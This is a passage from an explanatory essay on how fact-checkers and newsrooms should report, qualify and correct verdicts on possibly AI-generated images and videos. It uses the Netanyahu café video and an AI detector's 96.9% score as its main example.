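- "This happened as the caption says" needs evidence of the time, the place and the events.

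A reader who sees the first may easily come away believing the last.

#### What a forensic report should disclose

GIJN's guide advises journalists to name the tools they used, the tools' known limits and the meaning of any confidence level. They should also describe the file, including its quality and whether it is an original or a copy. In 2025, the response force could not reach a conclusion about a low-resolution video that appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks. A report that said only "inconclusive", without explaining that the resolution was too low, would leave readers wondering whether the experts had seen something suspicious.

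Several teams working separately, as in the Netanyahu case, give a stronger result than one team, provided they use different methods and reach their conclusions before comparing notes. A report should state whether the teams did both.

The standard of proof should also be higher for bigger claims. Tal Hagin, the information warfare analyst, told Chowdhury that showing a video on an official government account to be AI-generated is very different from doing so for a random TikTok video. The official video is less likely to be fake to begin with. A government can post a fake, but it has more to lose if somebody exposes it, and outsiders can usually find other records of what its leader did that day.

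Fact-checks that cite visible flaws need particular care. Full Fact's checkers cited glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, in 68 of the 112 checks, more often than any other kind of evidence. They cited watermarks, which *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* calls the strongest evidence, in 36, and expert testimony or analysis in 19. Glitches can be good evidence, but Netanyahu's doubters also believed they were finding glitches. A fact-check that points to a strange hand should explain why compression, a shadow or a dropped frame could not have caused it. Otherwise, readers could use the same method to dismiss genuine videos.

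In *LayLens* (2025), 15 people analysed ten manipulated images with a tool that explained its findings. They preferred simplified explanations to complex ones 65.3% of the time, and found them easier to understand but not significantly more accurate. A clear explanation of a wrong verdict might mislead people more than a bare score would, but the study can't show whether it does because all the images were manipulated.

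It probably helps if people rather than software deliver the verdict. In a UK survey reported in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 54.4% of respondents trusted fact-checking organisations to detect deepfakes reliably, 46.3% trusted scientific experts and 36.9% trusted AI-based technologies.

### One screenshot, three public statements

Take the screenshot that X users posted next to Netanyahu's café video, in which Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. An invented newsroom has to tell its readers about it. A bad statement would read:

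> AI detector finds Netanyahu café video is 96.9% likely to be fake.

The sentence turns a score into the probability of fakery and changes "AI-generated" to "fake", although a filter or a light edit could have triggered the tool. It doesn't name the detector, so nobody can look up its record. It also puts the accusation in the headline, where the most people will see it. A better version would be:

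> Hive, an AI detection tool, rated the Netanyahu café video as likely to be AI-generated. Such tools can make mistakes, so the result does not prove that the video is fake.

This names the tool, drops the misleading percentage and does not present the result as proof. But it still begins with the accusation, and its warning is so general that it would fit any result from any detector. A reader learns that the tool might be wrong without learning how often, or whether anything else bears on the question. A good statement would answer that question first:

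> **Netanyahu café video is very likely genuine, despite a detector's score**
>
> The video of Benjamin Netanyahu at the Sataf café is very likely genuine, meaning that this newsroom is at least 95% sure. The café posted its own photographs and videos of the visit, and the room matches a video that a design studio posted in September 2025. Three teams of forensic experts found no significant evidence of AI manipulation, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. A widely shared screenshot shows a score of 96.9% from the detector Hive, but the score is not the chance that the video is fake. In a test published in May 2026, Hive flagged four of 15 genuine photographs after light AI edits. The blurred background in the café video may explain the score, but Hive has not commented. This newsroom has examined only the copy on X, not the original recording.

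The headline now states the conclusion because some readers will read nothing else. Warren and colleagues' interviewees were aware that people sometimes remember only "true" or "false", even after a long explanation. The evidence from outside the file comes before the forensic results because it is stronger and readers can check it themselves. The statement includes the mixed results from Northwestern because doubters could discover the omission if they were left out.

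The article gives the percentage again, but only to explain a screenshot that many readers have already seen. The newsroom's own figure of 95% looks similar, but it is a judgment based on all the evidence, which the article shows. Readers might think that figure is too high or too low, but they won't have to guess what "very likely" means.

The figures on light edits come from the audit by Blachez and colleagues, which tested photographs rather than video and appeared nearly two months after the café visit. In the first hours, an editor would have had neither those figures nor the forensic results. An honest early statement could have said that one detector had flagged the video, that its error rate on such footage was unknown, and that the newsroom had asked the café for its own pictures. Mentioning that request would show readers what kind of evidence would settle the question.

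#### When the answer is "undetermined"

Some checks end inconclusively, and fact-checkers disagree about whether and how to publish them. Full Fact does not publish every inconclusive investigation. Several fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues had abandoned checks for lack of information, but the Polish fact-checker argued that "the lack of information is also information". A Nigerian journalist preferred to set out all the facts and let readers decide.

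If outlets publish only firm verdicts, readers may come to expect that checking always produces one, and anyone who searches for a doubtful recording will find the rumour and no reply to it. But publishing an inconclusive check on an obscure rumour could spread it. Of the 112 AI-related items in the Full Fact study, 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. The best rule is probably to publish an "undetermined" verdict only when the claim is already widespread or could do serious harm. Outlets should then explain which tests failed and why.

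### When a verdict is reversed

A verdict may change because a company updates its tool, because somebody finds a better copy of the file, or because the person who checked it made a mistake. Readers need to know which, since a faulty tool casts doubt on other verdicts that relied on it, while a better copy affects only the verdict on that file. A correction should give the new verdict, the old verdict with its date and the tool's version, and the parts of the story that still stand. When The Intercept corrected its report on the White House's altered arrest photograph, its finding that somebody had altered the picture did not change.

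The outlet should put the correction at the top of the original page, so that old links lead to it, and repeat it on every account that carried the mistake. The correction should also describe or show the discredited screenshot, clearly marked as withdrawn, because people who saw only the screenshot may not otherwise realise that the correction is about it.

A platform that mislabels a post should do more than correct the label. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) argues that users must be able to learn why a platform labelled their post, which parts it identified as generated or manipulated, and what consequences followed. If a wrong label reduced the reach of a photographer's post, removing it does not restore the lost audience. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms admit labelling errors openly and let people appeal. Most of their participants expected users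 to lose trust if they learned of such errors, even rare ones. When asked which mistake was worse, 47.5% said both were equally bad, 33.6% chose missing labels on AI images, and 17.4% chose wrong labels on human-made ones. A platform that followed these preferences would underrate the harm to a photographer whose evidence of a massacre is wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

#### Do corrections work?

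Corrections help people judge media more accurately, but they may not help a photographer wrongly accused of fakery. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged audiovisual clips, received corrective feedback and judged again. On one of the two sets of clips, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.2%, mostly because participants caught more fakes. They called genuine clips fake as often as before. They also changed their answers in roughly three out of ten assessments, sometimes from right to wrong.

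Everyone in that experiment received the feedback, but not everyone who sees a false verdict on X does. Hagin told Chowdhury that a patient explanation can easily go unnoticed, and that correcting a false claim takes far more effort than spreading it. In Schiff and colleagues' experiment, the fact-check that eliminated the liar's gain also reached participants immediately after the denial.

Chatbots may now be one of the better ways to get corrections to the public. In Full Fact's trial, some chatbots corrected their answers once a fact-check had appeared, so people who ask a chatbot about a picture may receive a correction they would never have looked for. This is a practical reason for fact-checkers to describe the disputed picture in plain words and state the verdict in the first sentence, where both software and people can find it.

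### Does admitting uncertainty help people who deny the truth?

A government accused of a massacre could quote "very likely authentic" as proof that even the experts have doubts. This is a real danger, since politicians in experiments by Schiff and colleagues gained support by saying that nobody can know what is true these days, and vague statements of uncertainty reduced trust in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

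But stating uncertainty precisely reduced trust only a little. One of the van der Bles experiments used a contested subject, migration to the UK. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty did not affect them differently from anyone else. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) gives its conclusion in its title. However, none of the van der Bles experiments included an opponent who used the admitted uncertainty against the source. A better test would show people a genuine disputed photograph with a verdict of either "authentic" or "very likely authentic", the second with reasons, and follow both with a denial from the politician it embarrasses.

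Until somebody runs that test, the case for admitting uncertainty rests partly on the likely effects of claiming certainty. Netanyahu's doubters moved on to a new clue whenever someone disproved the last one, so deleting "very likely" from the verdict probably wouldn't have stopped them. And an outlet that wrongly claims certainty gives later deniers a real mistake to cite.

Careful wording can also leave deniers less to quote. The cause of Hive's 96.9% score is uncertain, but the evidence that Netanyahu visited the café doesn't depend on it. A statement that presents the evidence for the visit first, and then discusses the score separately, gives deniers only doubt about the software to quote.
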